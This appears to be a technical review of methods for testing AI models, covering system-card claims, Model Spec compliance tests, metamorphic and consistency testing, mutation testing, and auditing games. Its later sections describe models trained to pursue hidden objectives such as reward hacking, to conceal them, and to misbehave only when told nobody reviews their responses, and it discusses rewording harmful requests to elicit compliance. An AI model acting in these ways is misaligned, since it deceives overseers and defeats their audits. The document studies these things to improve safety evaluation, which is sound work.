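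At least 10 of the 19 confirmed failures contradict none of the developers' claims. Six are responses from Claude Opus 4.8 on violent or otherwise harmful subjects, where they contradicted neither of the two claims that LEST could check. Four are responses from GPT-5.5 on fairness, and the researchers found no fairness claims in its system card. A developer that makes fewer claims has fewer that can be contradicted, so the number of contradicted claims is a poor way to compare models. A benchmark organised by harm would have counted all 10 failures.

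### Whether a system card is a specification

If a program sorts one list badly, the specification "this program sorts any list" is false, but an earlier report that it sorted 10,000 test lists correctly is still true. Much of a system card consists of reports like this. For example, a developer may report that a model refused 98% of the requests in the developer's own test. A harmful response to some other request would not make that figure false, and the developer has not promised that it will hold elsewhere.

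Claims that a model sometimes fails raise a different difficulty. Moshood and colleagues discuss the claim that models "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". This claim predicts some harmful responses, so they rightly do not count one as evidence against it. Refuting it would take evidence that the model complies almost never or almost always, but "occasionally" does not specify a rate. If it meant at least one attempt in 100, then 300 independent attempts without a harmful response would be good evidence against the claim, because the chance of seeing none if it were true would be at most about 5%.

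The researchers are less careful with their leading example, which concerns a claim in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card about results on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias in answers to questions. According to the card, the model declines to answer some questions that it has enough information to answer, and this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The researchers count the claim as contradicted because they got the model to list slurs against one ethnic group after it had refused a similar request about another, and it did so again in four further runs.

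The failure is real and repeatable, but the sentence is about what happens when the model declines to answer, and here the model answered. The sentence becomes a general promise only if its last few words are read on their own. This is the only fairness claim among the six, so on a stricter reading the count falls to five. The researchers disagreed more about which claims a refusal check suits than about any other label. Their agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.86 on whether a claim was testable.

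One argument for LEST is that a developer that publishes a claim about its model invites others to check it. People read system cards to learn how a model will behave when they use it, so they would want to know if a reported refusal rate falls sharply when someone rewords the requests. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan similarly argues that developers should be more open about how closely their models follow their behaviour documents, and should report it.

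This is a good reason to run the tests, but not every failure contradicts a claim. When a claim reports a measurement, a failure on other requests can show at most that the result does not carry over to them.

### Testing models against behaviour documents

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are closer to what testers mean by a specification, because they state what a model should do. Developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists on writing them. The documents do not guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A tester can still count each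 departure from the document as a failure, just as with a program that its author knows to be unfinished.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was an early audit of this sort. It covered 46 statements from OpenAI's document, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an older Google chatbot. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts, the researchers kept 20 for each statement, and language models judged the responses of 16 models from 2024 and 2025. In the main comparison, each company's model judged its own responses, because the researchers reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules in its own judgement. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

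A model might grade its own responses too leniently, but judge models from three companies gave similar average scores. The percentages do not estimate how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that had drawn both good and bad responses. The Google figure is also hard to compare with the others, because it measures Gemini models against rules written for a different chatbot.

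*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests, a set of 596 prompts covering 225 "focus areas", each an important clause in the Model Spec. A failed prompt therefore points to a particular clause, as in a traceability table. The paper does not mention software testing, so this is a parallel idea.

Each prompt has a short rubric. In one test, the developer's instructions allow only a single haiku per response and the user asks for three. The rubric accepts only one haiku. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. Part of the rise comes from changes to the Model Spec after OpenAI had trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because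 the evaluation doesn't weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also simple, everyday ones that aren't designed to trick the model.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) describes a more hostile test that pressures models over several turns of conversation. The paper divides Anthropic's document into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197.

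Three studies have counted 46, 197 and 225 testable units in OpenAI's document, and a fourth, discussed below, found 405 rules. The document changed between some of these counts, but much of the difference probably comes from how finely each group divided the text. Engineering requirements are usually numbered, so two testers can agree on how many lack a test. For a behaviour document written in prose, a claim that tests cover 90% of the requirements means little until someone has defined the list.

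A developer whose models fail to follow its own document can also rewrite that document, but it cannot rewrite the law. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of whether AI agents comply with EU law. When agents in the LARA study were given the text of the law and worked examples of the breaches to avoid, their average compliance rose only from 31% to 44%.

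### When two rules conflict

A test against a specification assumes that some response would pass. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) checks whether that is true of an earlier version of the Model Spec. It writes each of the spec's 405 rules as a precondition, which states when the rule applies, and a postcondition, which states what the model must then do. Two rules are inconsistent if some situation meets both preconditions and no response can meet both postconditions. The paper compares only rules of equal authority, because the Model Spec already states which rule takes precedence when their authority differs.

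There are more than 80,000 possible pairs of rules, so the researchers grouped related rules into 32 sets and had a language model search each set for conflicts. For each one, the model had to describe a specific situation in which the rules clash and show that nothing else in the document resolves the clash. It reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five.

One of the five reports describes a user who asks a model to add comments to some code and return only the code. The code contains a syntax error. One rule tells the model to change only what it was asked to change, and another says that code should normally run. The model breaks the first rule if it fixes the error and the second if it doesn't. A grader who applied both rules strictly would fail every response, and the score would reflect a fault in the document. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports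 and began discussing them.

### From detailed rules towards judgement

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, after all of these tests of its models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that an earlier version was meant to cover every reason a model should refuse a request. The new version is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement where their instructions do not explicitly cover a situation. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style.

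Parts of the document have probably become harder to test. Ahmed and colleagues found it straightforward to check an older rule that refusals should typically take one sentence. Under the new text, the model should consider how a user might respond if shown overlooked consequences or given a chance to reconsider. Two graders could accept that principle but disagree about whether a response follows it.

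However, the change is smaller than it may appear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two versions and finds the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. He still considers the spec a document of rules for action. Under one rule, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. Evaluators can check compliance by giving an agent a task that looks simulated and seeing whether it is careless about damage. The rules that matter most for safety may therefore be about as testable as before.

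Detailed rules can also produce bad verdicts. An older rule on preventing imminent harm required a disclaimer and allowed only generic advice. The judges in *SpecEval* marked responses that explained how to perform CPR as non-compliant, even though CPR might prevent the harm. A grader with more freedom to consider the rule's purpose might well have accepted them. Broader principles could bring verdicts closer to what the developer intended, even if graders agreed less often.

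Testers then depend heavily on the document's worked examples to see what the developer expects. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give no guidance on difficult cases. To cover those cases, a tester has to decide what the right response is and write it into a rubric. Guo and Wolfe found that rubrics made grading more accurate even with the older, more detailed text. As the document becomes more general, the rubrics contain more of the actual standard, and readers would need to see them to know what a compliance score measures.

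## Metamorphic relations between responses

Metamorphic testing lets a tester find some failures without deciding what a good response looks like, as the writer of a rubric must. The tester gives the system two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. If they aren't, at least one output is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

### The sine example and the general rule

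T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu introduced metamorphic testing in a 1998 technical report. The usual illustration is a program that computes sines. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, a tester can check the program without knowing the sine of 0.5 by running it on 0.5 and on π − 0.5, which is about 2.6416. The two results should match except for tiny rounding differences, so if the program returns 0.4794 for one and 0.4812 for the other, it has a fault.

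Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general form as:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here f is the system under test and x₁ to xₙ are two or more inputs. Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation on the left, the outputs must satisfy the relation on the right. For the sine program, the input relation is x₂ = π − x₁ and the output relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂). The whole rule is called a metamorphic relation. It must be a necessary property, meaning that every correct program satisfies it, so a violation proves that the program is faulty. Satisfying the relation doesn't prove that the program is correct, since a program that returns 0 for every input also satisfies the sine relation.

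The outputs do not have to be equal. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search engine, which should find more results for "software" than for "software testing". The table shows some relations for the systems discussed earlier.

| System | Change to the input | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | Put the same numbers in another order | The output stays the same |
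| Sorting program | Add one number | The output gets one number longer |
| Chatbot asked about paracetamol | Reword the question | The daily maximum stays the same |
| Chatbot asked about paracetamol | Say that the patient is four years old | The dose goes down |
| Chatbot asked for harmful help | Translate the request | A refusal stays a refusal |

Testers need to choose relations carefully because one relation can miss a fault that another reveals. Reordering the input doesn't expose the sorting program that drops duplicates, since it returns [1, 2] for both [2, 1, 2] and [2, 2, 1]. Adding a second 2 to the list [2, 1] does expose it, because the output should get longer but is still [1, 2].

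### Relations for language tasks

Testing researchers have applied this technique extensively to language models. An early and influential example is CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, which Racharak and colleagues describe as drawing on metamorphic testing. One of its tests changes a person's name in a sentence and checks that the software still rates the sentence as equally positive or negative.

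Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 of them. The most common kind changes the text in a way that should produce an equivalent answer. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 with 36 of these relations, using about 560,000 groups of related inputs. The models had to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate how positive a text is, or name the relationship between two people or things.

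On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18% of groups. The figure was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, and across tasks it ranged from 12% for answering questions to 32% for naming relationships. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool that ran these tests and gives an example. The tool gave GPT-4o a sentence saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked what features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown". When the tool added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque". The researchers consider "unknown" correct because they take a cirque to be a feature that forms glaciers, not one that glaciers form. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the test detects the inconsistency whichever answer is correct.

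The researchers also read 967 of the violations (the paper's introduction gives 937) and judged 62% to be real failures. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Many false alarms came from changes that altered the input too much or too little. Others arose when the software compared answers. It treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity in meaning scores above 0.8, which works badly when a question has several right answers. For instance, both "son" and "successor" correctly describe how Charles II was related to Charles I.

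The test questions came from datasets with known answers, so the researchers could also see what the relations missed. The model's answer to the original question was wrong in about 37% of groups. In 10% of all groups, the answer was wrong and the relation was violated, so the relations caught roughly a quarter of the wrong answers overall, and only about one in eight in question answering. In another 11% of groups, the original answer was right but the relation was violated, usually because something went wrong with the changed input. Cho and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of test complement each other. That seems right, although some of the 11% must be false alarms.

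*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies published up to April 2026. Seventy use metamorphic testing on language models, 34 use language models to help with metamorphic testing, and some do both. Chen, who helped introduce the technique in 1998, co-wrote the survey, so this work clearly descends from testing research. The survey groups applications under false facts, fairness, robustness, code, and complex systems such as agents. It has no separate category for refusing harmful requests.

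### Harmful requests and protected attributes

Some researchers have applied metamorphic testing to harmful requests. *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing* (Xing, Huang and Zhao, 2026) introduces LLMSafetyChoice, a multilingual benchmark for harmful content. Moshood and colleagues report that it has seven metamorphic relations. Their own method, LEST, also changes the wording of harmful requests and checks whether the model still refuses.

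Fairness tests are more common. The tester changes only a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, ethnicity or religion, and expects the model to treat the person the same way. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025), for example, asks a model to assess a loan application from a male applicant and then from a female one. Other relations in *GenFair* remove an attribute or replace several at once.

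Two such responses will rarely match word for word, so the tester has to decide what to compare. *GenFair* compares their tone. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis from East Carolina University, tried both tone and sentiment. Relations based on tone flagged up to 2,200 violations, while those based on sentiment flagged fewer than 500. The larger number could mean that tone reveals subtler bias, or that it varies more for harmless reasons. *Meta-Fair* (2025), which tested 12 models with 14 relations, uses language models both to write the tests and to compare the responses. This saves labour, but the results again depend on a judge that can make errors. A metamorphic relation removes the need for an expected answer, but the tester still needs an oracle to decide whether two responses match.

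A fairness relation can also require equal treatment where different treatment is correct. A doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant before recommending a drug, and an 18-year-old and a 65-year-old may need different career advice. Changing the applicant's sex in a loan application is a much safer test, because a fair lender should ignore it.

*Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) rewords questions that are likely to draw out a biased answer, making the bias harder for the model to avoid. With six relations and 385 questions, it found up to 14% more hidden biases in six models than existing tools did.

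### Consistency checks by safety researchers

Machine learning safety researchers have used the same logic for a different purpose, scalable oversight, which means supervising models whose answers people cannot check. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that people can still notice when such a model contradicts itself. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup contradicts itself if it gives the team a lower chance of getting through the group stage.

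The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.09% of 200,000 such positions (about 180), its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5, so it must have misjudged at least one of the boards by more than 0.25. An algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

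They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events and counted serious violations of four rules:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move in the only possible direction over time, as with a world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
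| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule links the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For 78 of them (5%), it denied bail but granted it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

These models are old, and current ones may well contradict themselves less. Even so, improving on one check may not make a model more consistent in general. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Each rise amounts to five more violations, so chance could explain both, but there is no sign that the improvement spread to the other checks.

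Fluri and colleagues cite the literature on metamorphic testing and write that their approach "can be seen as an instance of" it. The idea has therefore transferred to safety research, although it is unclear from the wording whether they started from metamorphic testing or noticed the resemblance later. They also borrow the terms "soundness" and "completeness", but swap the meanings used in Barr and colleagues' survey of oracles, so they call a check sound if it raises no false alarms. One paper is not enough to show how widely safety evaluators use the idea.

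### When rewording changes the question

Cho and colleagues contrast language with arithmetic. A program that squares numbers must return the same result for x and −x. A tester can change the sign exactly, but rewording a text may also change its meaning. Changing "great" to "superb" in a film review should not turn a positive review into a negative one, but it could reasonably raise the review's score on a fine scale. One automatic misspelling in the experiments turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a wrong answer to a question garbled that badly is not necessarily a failure of the model.

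The problem is worse for harmful requests, because a small change in wording can change what the user seems to want. "How do I get into a car without the key?" could come from someone locked out of their own car, while "How do thieves get into cars without the key?" could come from a worried owner or a thief. A model might reasonably answer them differently, so treating them alike is not a necessary property of a correct model. The LEST study found that many apparent failures come from requests that have lost their harmful intent.

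Testers can try to filter out bad rewordings. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and apply it in both directions:

score = min( P(x′ follows from x), P(x follows from x′) )

Here x is the original text and x′ the changed one. If x′ adds something new, it no longer follows from x, and if x′ leaves something out, x no longer follows from x′. Taking the lower of the two probabilities penalises both errors. A second filter removes changes that make the text read unnaturally.

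The researchers tested small models that classify film reviews, news stories and software problem reports. They aimed their changes at the words that most influenced a model's decision, and found 2.3 times as many failures that passed the filters as simpler methods did. They report that human readers mostly agreed that accepted changes kept the correct label. But in one of their examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which scores 0.65. A model that reclassified this review as negative would arguably be right, so people still need to read the failures, as Moshood and colleagues did.

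### When the same request gets different responses

A relation can also fail by chance, even if the rewording is perfect. Suppose a model refuses each of two equivalent requests 95% of the time. A tester who sends each request once will see one refusal and one compliance with probability:

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

The two responses disagree 9.5% of the time, although the model treats the requests identically. Over 1,000 such pairs, the tester would record about 95 violations, none of which reflects a real difference. For any refusal rate r, the chance of disagreement is 2r(1 − r), which reaches 50% when the model refuses half the time.

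The solution is to compare refusal rates instead of single responses. The tester sends each request many times and requires that:

|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ

Here r₁ and r₂ are the refusal rates for the two requests, and δ is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. Choosing δ requires judgement, since a difference of two percentage points might matter for requests about weapons but not for requests about swearing.

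The measured rates are also uncertain. If both requests have a true refusal rate of 95% and each is run 100 times, the measured rates will differ by more than about 6 points one time in 20. With 1,000 runs of each, that margin falls to about 2 points. A tester should therefore report a violation only when the measured difference exceeds δ by more than chance would explain. Testing a single pair this way can take hundreds or thousands of responses instead of two.

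Fluri and colleagues used a similar method for forecasts. They asked each question several times, took the median answer, and counted a violation as serious only if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. To see how much randomness remained, they also repeated questions without rewording them. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the serious violations.

Comparing refusal rates directly shows the effect of rewording more clearly than counting how often reworded pairs disagree and subtracting how often identical requests disagree. If the two requests have refusal rates r₁ and r₂, the subtraction leaves only (r₁ − r₂)². For example, if a model refuses the original request 95% of the time and the reworded one 85% of the time, single responses to the two requests disagree 18.5% of the time. Repeating the same request gives disagreement of 9.5% for the original and 25.5% for the reworded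 version, an average of 17.5%. The subtraction therefore gives a difference of 1 point, although the refusal rates differ by 10 points. A tester with many pairs can run each request once and compare the overall refusal rates, but changes in opposite directions will then cancel out.

In *GenFair*, Srinivasan and Abdel report fault detection rates of 73% for GPT-4 and 69% for Llama 3, higher than two older methods of generating fairness tests achieved. But they collected only one response per test, at a temperature of 0.7, and they describe the responses as deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with that setting. Because they did not repeat identical requests, they cannot tell how often the tone would have changed without any change to the request, so the 73% does not measure how often GPT-4 discriminates.

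Repetition does not solve every problem, however. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 failing groups nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, which seems generous given that the other 38% failed in five or fewer. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real failures recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. A badly reworded question can produce a different answer from the original on every run because it is a different question. A tester who keeps only the most repeatable violations may therefore keep many false alarms.

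### Models that are consistently wrong

A language model can satisfy metamorphic relations and still behave wrongly, like the sine program that always returns 0. A model that fully helps with every harmful request, in any wording or language, satisfies every relation that requires equal treatment of equivalent requests, and so does a model that refuses everything. Zheng and colleagues note the same weakness in tests for false facts, which miss a false claim if the model repeats it in every version of its answer. Cho and colleagues' results suggest that this is common, since about three-quarters of the wrong answers in their experiments violated no relation.

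Requiring a model to treat two requests differently catches only some failures. Suppose a tester requires different treatment for a request for bomb-making instructions and a question about the history of explosives. A model that answers everything would fail, but one that gave the instructions and refused to discuss the history would pass. To catch the second model, the tester has to say which request it should refuse. Comparing the responses cannot settle that, so the verdict has to come from a specification, a person or a judge.

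Metamorphic relations are most useful in safety testing when they extend a judgement that someone has already made. Once a person has confirmed that a model should refuse a certain request, the tester can apply that verdict to every faithful rewording and translation of it.

Consistency checks offer less help in finding hidden aims. Fluri and colleagues suggest that they could one day help detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. But a model that gave the same false answer to every version of a question would pass. The researchers also warn against trusting a future model absolutely just because it passes simple consistency checks.

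## Mutation testing and deliberately planted faults

A program can pass every test because it is correct or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing checks the tests. The tester makes many copies of the program, puts a small fault in each, and counts how many the tests catch. Safety researchers do something similar when they train language models to have hidden unwanted behaviours and see whether auditors can find them.

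### Scoring a set of tests

Researchers usually trace mutation testing to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward's *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). A mutant is a copy of a program with a planted fault. The tests kill the mutant if any of them gives a different result for it than for the original program. Otherwise, the mutant survives.

Suppose a sorting program goes through a list of n numbers n − 1 times, comparing neighbours and swapping them if the first is larger. The tester has one test, the list 3, 1, 2, and makes four mutants:

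| Change to the program | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Killed? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap if the first number is smaller | 3, 2, 1 | Yes |
| Never compare the last two numbers | 1, 3, 2 | Yes |
| Go through the list one time too few | 1, 2, 3 | No |
| Swap equal numbers too | 1, 2, 3 | No |

The third mutant reveals a gap in the tests, because it would return 2, 1, 3 for the list 3, 2, 1. No test can kill the fourth, since swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. It is an equivalent mutant, one that behaves like the original on every input. Testers leave equivalent mutants out of the mutation score:

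mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

Here the score is 2/3, or 67%, and it rises to 100% if the tester adds the list 3, 2, 1.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, works through a similar case with a program that converts line endings in text files. The tests kill one of four mutants, a score of 25%, or 33% if the one equivalent mutant is excluded. One of the other mutants survives even a test that should expose it, because the original program has a real fault and fails in the same way. One of the textbook's authors had used the program regularly and believed it was correct. Mutation testing compares a mutant's output with the original program's output, not with the correct output, so testers still need an oracle.

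Surviving mutants can also guide new tests. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), a language model wrote tests for ordinary Python code, then received a list of the surviving mutants and wrote more tests to kill them. The new tests killed 78% of the survivors on average.

### What the score assumes

Nobody can plant every possible fault, so mutation testing relies on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that the faulty programs programmers write differ only slightly from correct ones. The coupling effect, as DeMillo and colleagues describe it, is that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too.

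Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, claim only that a program that passes is either correct or "pathological", meaning not even close to correct. They proved that the coupling effect holds for some restricted kinds of program, such as decision tables, which list the actions to take under each combination of conditions. *Fault-Based Testing* gives an informal reason to expect the effect in other programs too. A complex fault amounts to several small changes, and a test that catches one of them may catch the whole fault, provided the other changes do not mask it.

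Equivalent mutants are a practical problem because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. It is risky to assume that a mutant is equivalent because it has survived many attempts to kill it. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, gave a language model up to ten rounds to write a test that would kill each mutant. When the model failed to find one, it often labelled the mutant equivalent, but most of the mutants it labelled this way were not equivalent.

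### Changing the prompt or changing the system

Most papers that use the word "mutation" about language model safety mean changing a prompt, as Moshood and colleagues do when they reword harmful requests to test whether a model will respond harmfully. Automated prompt search, often called fuzzing, also tests the model, by generating large numbers of prompts to find some that make it misbehave. Mutation testing in the older sense evaluates the tests by changing the system and checking whether they detect the change. A changed version that they miss, called a surviving mutant, counts against the tests.

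The difference is less obvious for AI agents, whose developers write standing instructions into a prompt. Those instructions are part of the system under test, so changing them does create a mutant. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines such mutants, as well as others that change an agent's tools, model or context. A good set of tests should detect the deletion of an instruction from the prompt, but a well-designed agent should behave much the same if a word is only replaced with a synonym.

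Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied the method to ten systems in which several agents share the work. In one, an agent passes customers either to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seat bookings. A typical mutant gives the question-answering agent permission to change bookings. They ran each test three times on the mutant and counted the mutant as killed if at least two runs differed from the original system's usual behaviour.

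Of the 1,084 mutants, 177 could lead an agent to use a tool that the original system forbade. Three sets of tests, modelled on common practice, caught 40%, 50% and 56% of these. Such tests mostly check that agents can do their jobs, and an agent with an extra permission can still do its job. A fourth set, which attempts every forbidden action, caught all 177. But the count includes only mutants that this fourth set could expose, so its 100% score was guaranteed. If some dangerous mutants escaped all four sets, the other three percentages are too high as well.

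Random behaviour creates another difficulty, because even an unchanged copy can seem to behave differently. Suppose a system departs from its usual behaviour in 10% of runs. The chance that at least two of three runs depart is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

With 20 independent tests, an unchanged copy has a 43% chance of being "killed" at least once. A tester can measure how often this happens by hiding some unchanged copies among the mutants.

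Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite the 1978 paper and follow its method closely, so mutation testing has clearly transferred to systems built around language models. They did not alter the models themselves, but they note that two earlier tools, DeepMutation and MuNN, create mutants of neural networks by changing their weights, internal activity or training data.

### Model organisms and auditing games

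Safety researchers plant faults in a language model by training it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's responses, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

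*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent that could run the audit repeatedly. It includes 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each given one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many ordinary responses, while others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to admit it. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations that show it or invented documents that describe the model as having it. To stop confessions, they either trained the model only on good examples of concealment or also penalised examples of confessing. Adding the penalties worked better.

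The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model decided whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Have the model continue plain text, using many openings from a helper model | 58.0% |
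| Have the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supply the first words of the model's response, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered almost as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and from good examples of concealment. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and from penalties for confessing. No tool raised the success rate for the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

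In mutation testing terms, each model with a planted fault is a mutant, and the auditor with its tools is the set of tests. This comparison is the report's own. *AuditBench* cites no work on mutation testing, so model organisms are best described as a parallel idea. The comparison is useful because testers have learned over decades how a score based on planted faults can mislead.

### Reading a detection rate as a mutation score

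An average detection rate doesn't show which faults an auditor finds. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found them in 37 and 41 runs. A mutation tester scores the whole set of tests together, so a low-scoring test is worth adding if it kills mutants that the others miss. By that standard, an auditor should use Petri in some runs, even though it lowers the average detection rate.

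Mutation testing also guards against false alarms. The tests must pass on the original program, so a test that fails every program earns no credit. *AuditBench* gives the investigator credit for one right guess out of ten and does not penalise the other nine. An investigator that had memorised the published list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the investigator did with any of the tools.

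The results for the worst tool in the table show that false alarms are a real problem. Models adjusted to be more honest often produced false confessions, and the investigator wasted time pursuing them. Running the same audit on unmodified models would show how often an auditor reports a fault that nobody planted. Those models may have problems of their own, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, so a person would need to check whether each report was false.

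### Planted behaviours that do not appear

It is unfair to blame an auditor for missing a behaviour that the model never shows. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models for this problem and ran their experiment only on those that passed. All 13 were based on Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the Llama models that produced the rates above.

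To pass, a model had to show its intended behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. The researchers also had to be confident that this rate was more than 20 percentage points above that of ordinary Qwen3-14B. Seven models passed. The six that failed included those meant to flatter users, to promote themselves and to favour Russia.

Those six resemble equivalent mutants, but failing the check does not prove equivalence. A model that showed its planted behaviour in 40% of responses would fail, even though an auditor could certainly find the behaviour. A model would also fail if ordinary Qwen3-14B behaved the same way nearly as often, which is closer to true equivalence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than unmodified Llama, so none appears to be an exact equivalent. But weakly planted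 behaviours could still make their auditing tools look worse than they are.

Suppose researchers plant behaviours in 20 models, four of which do not show them in testing, and an audit catches 12. The detection rate is 60% (12/20) if they count every model and 75% (12/16) if they leave out those four. The second figure, the mutation score, is the better measure of the audit. If two of the four do have the behaviour, but only in situations the researchers did not try, the correct score is 67% (12/18). Readers can judge such a result only if the researchers report how many models they trained, how many showed the behaviour, and how many the audit caught.

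Researchers who plant a behaviour have an advantage over ordinary mutation testers, because they know what they planted and can try to trigger it. If the trigger has not been tried, not seeing the behaviour is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Kane and colleagues trained five other models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the responses. Ten techniques for drawing out an admission, with 100 responses each, worked no better on these models than on five control models without the behaviour. Someone who did not know the trigger might have set all five aside as equivalent, the same error that Straubinger and colleagues found with ordinary programs.

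Kane and colleagues could tell the models apart by training them a little further on examples of the unwanted behaviour. This training adjusted only a small share of each model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Models that already had the hidden behaviour learned to show it widely, and faster than the controls did.

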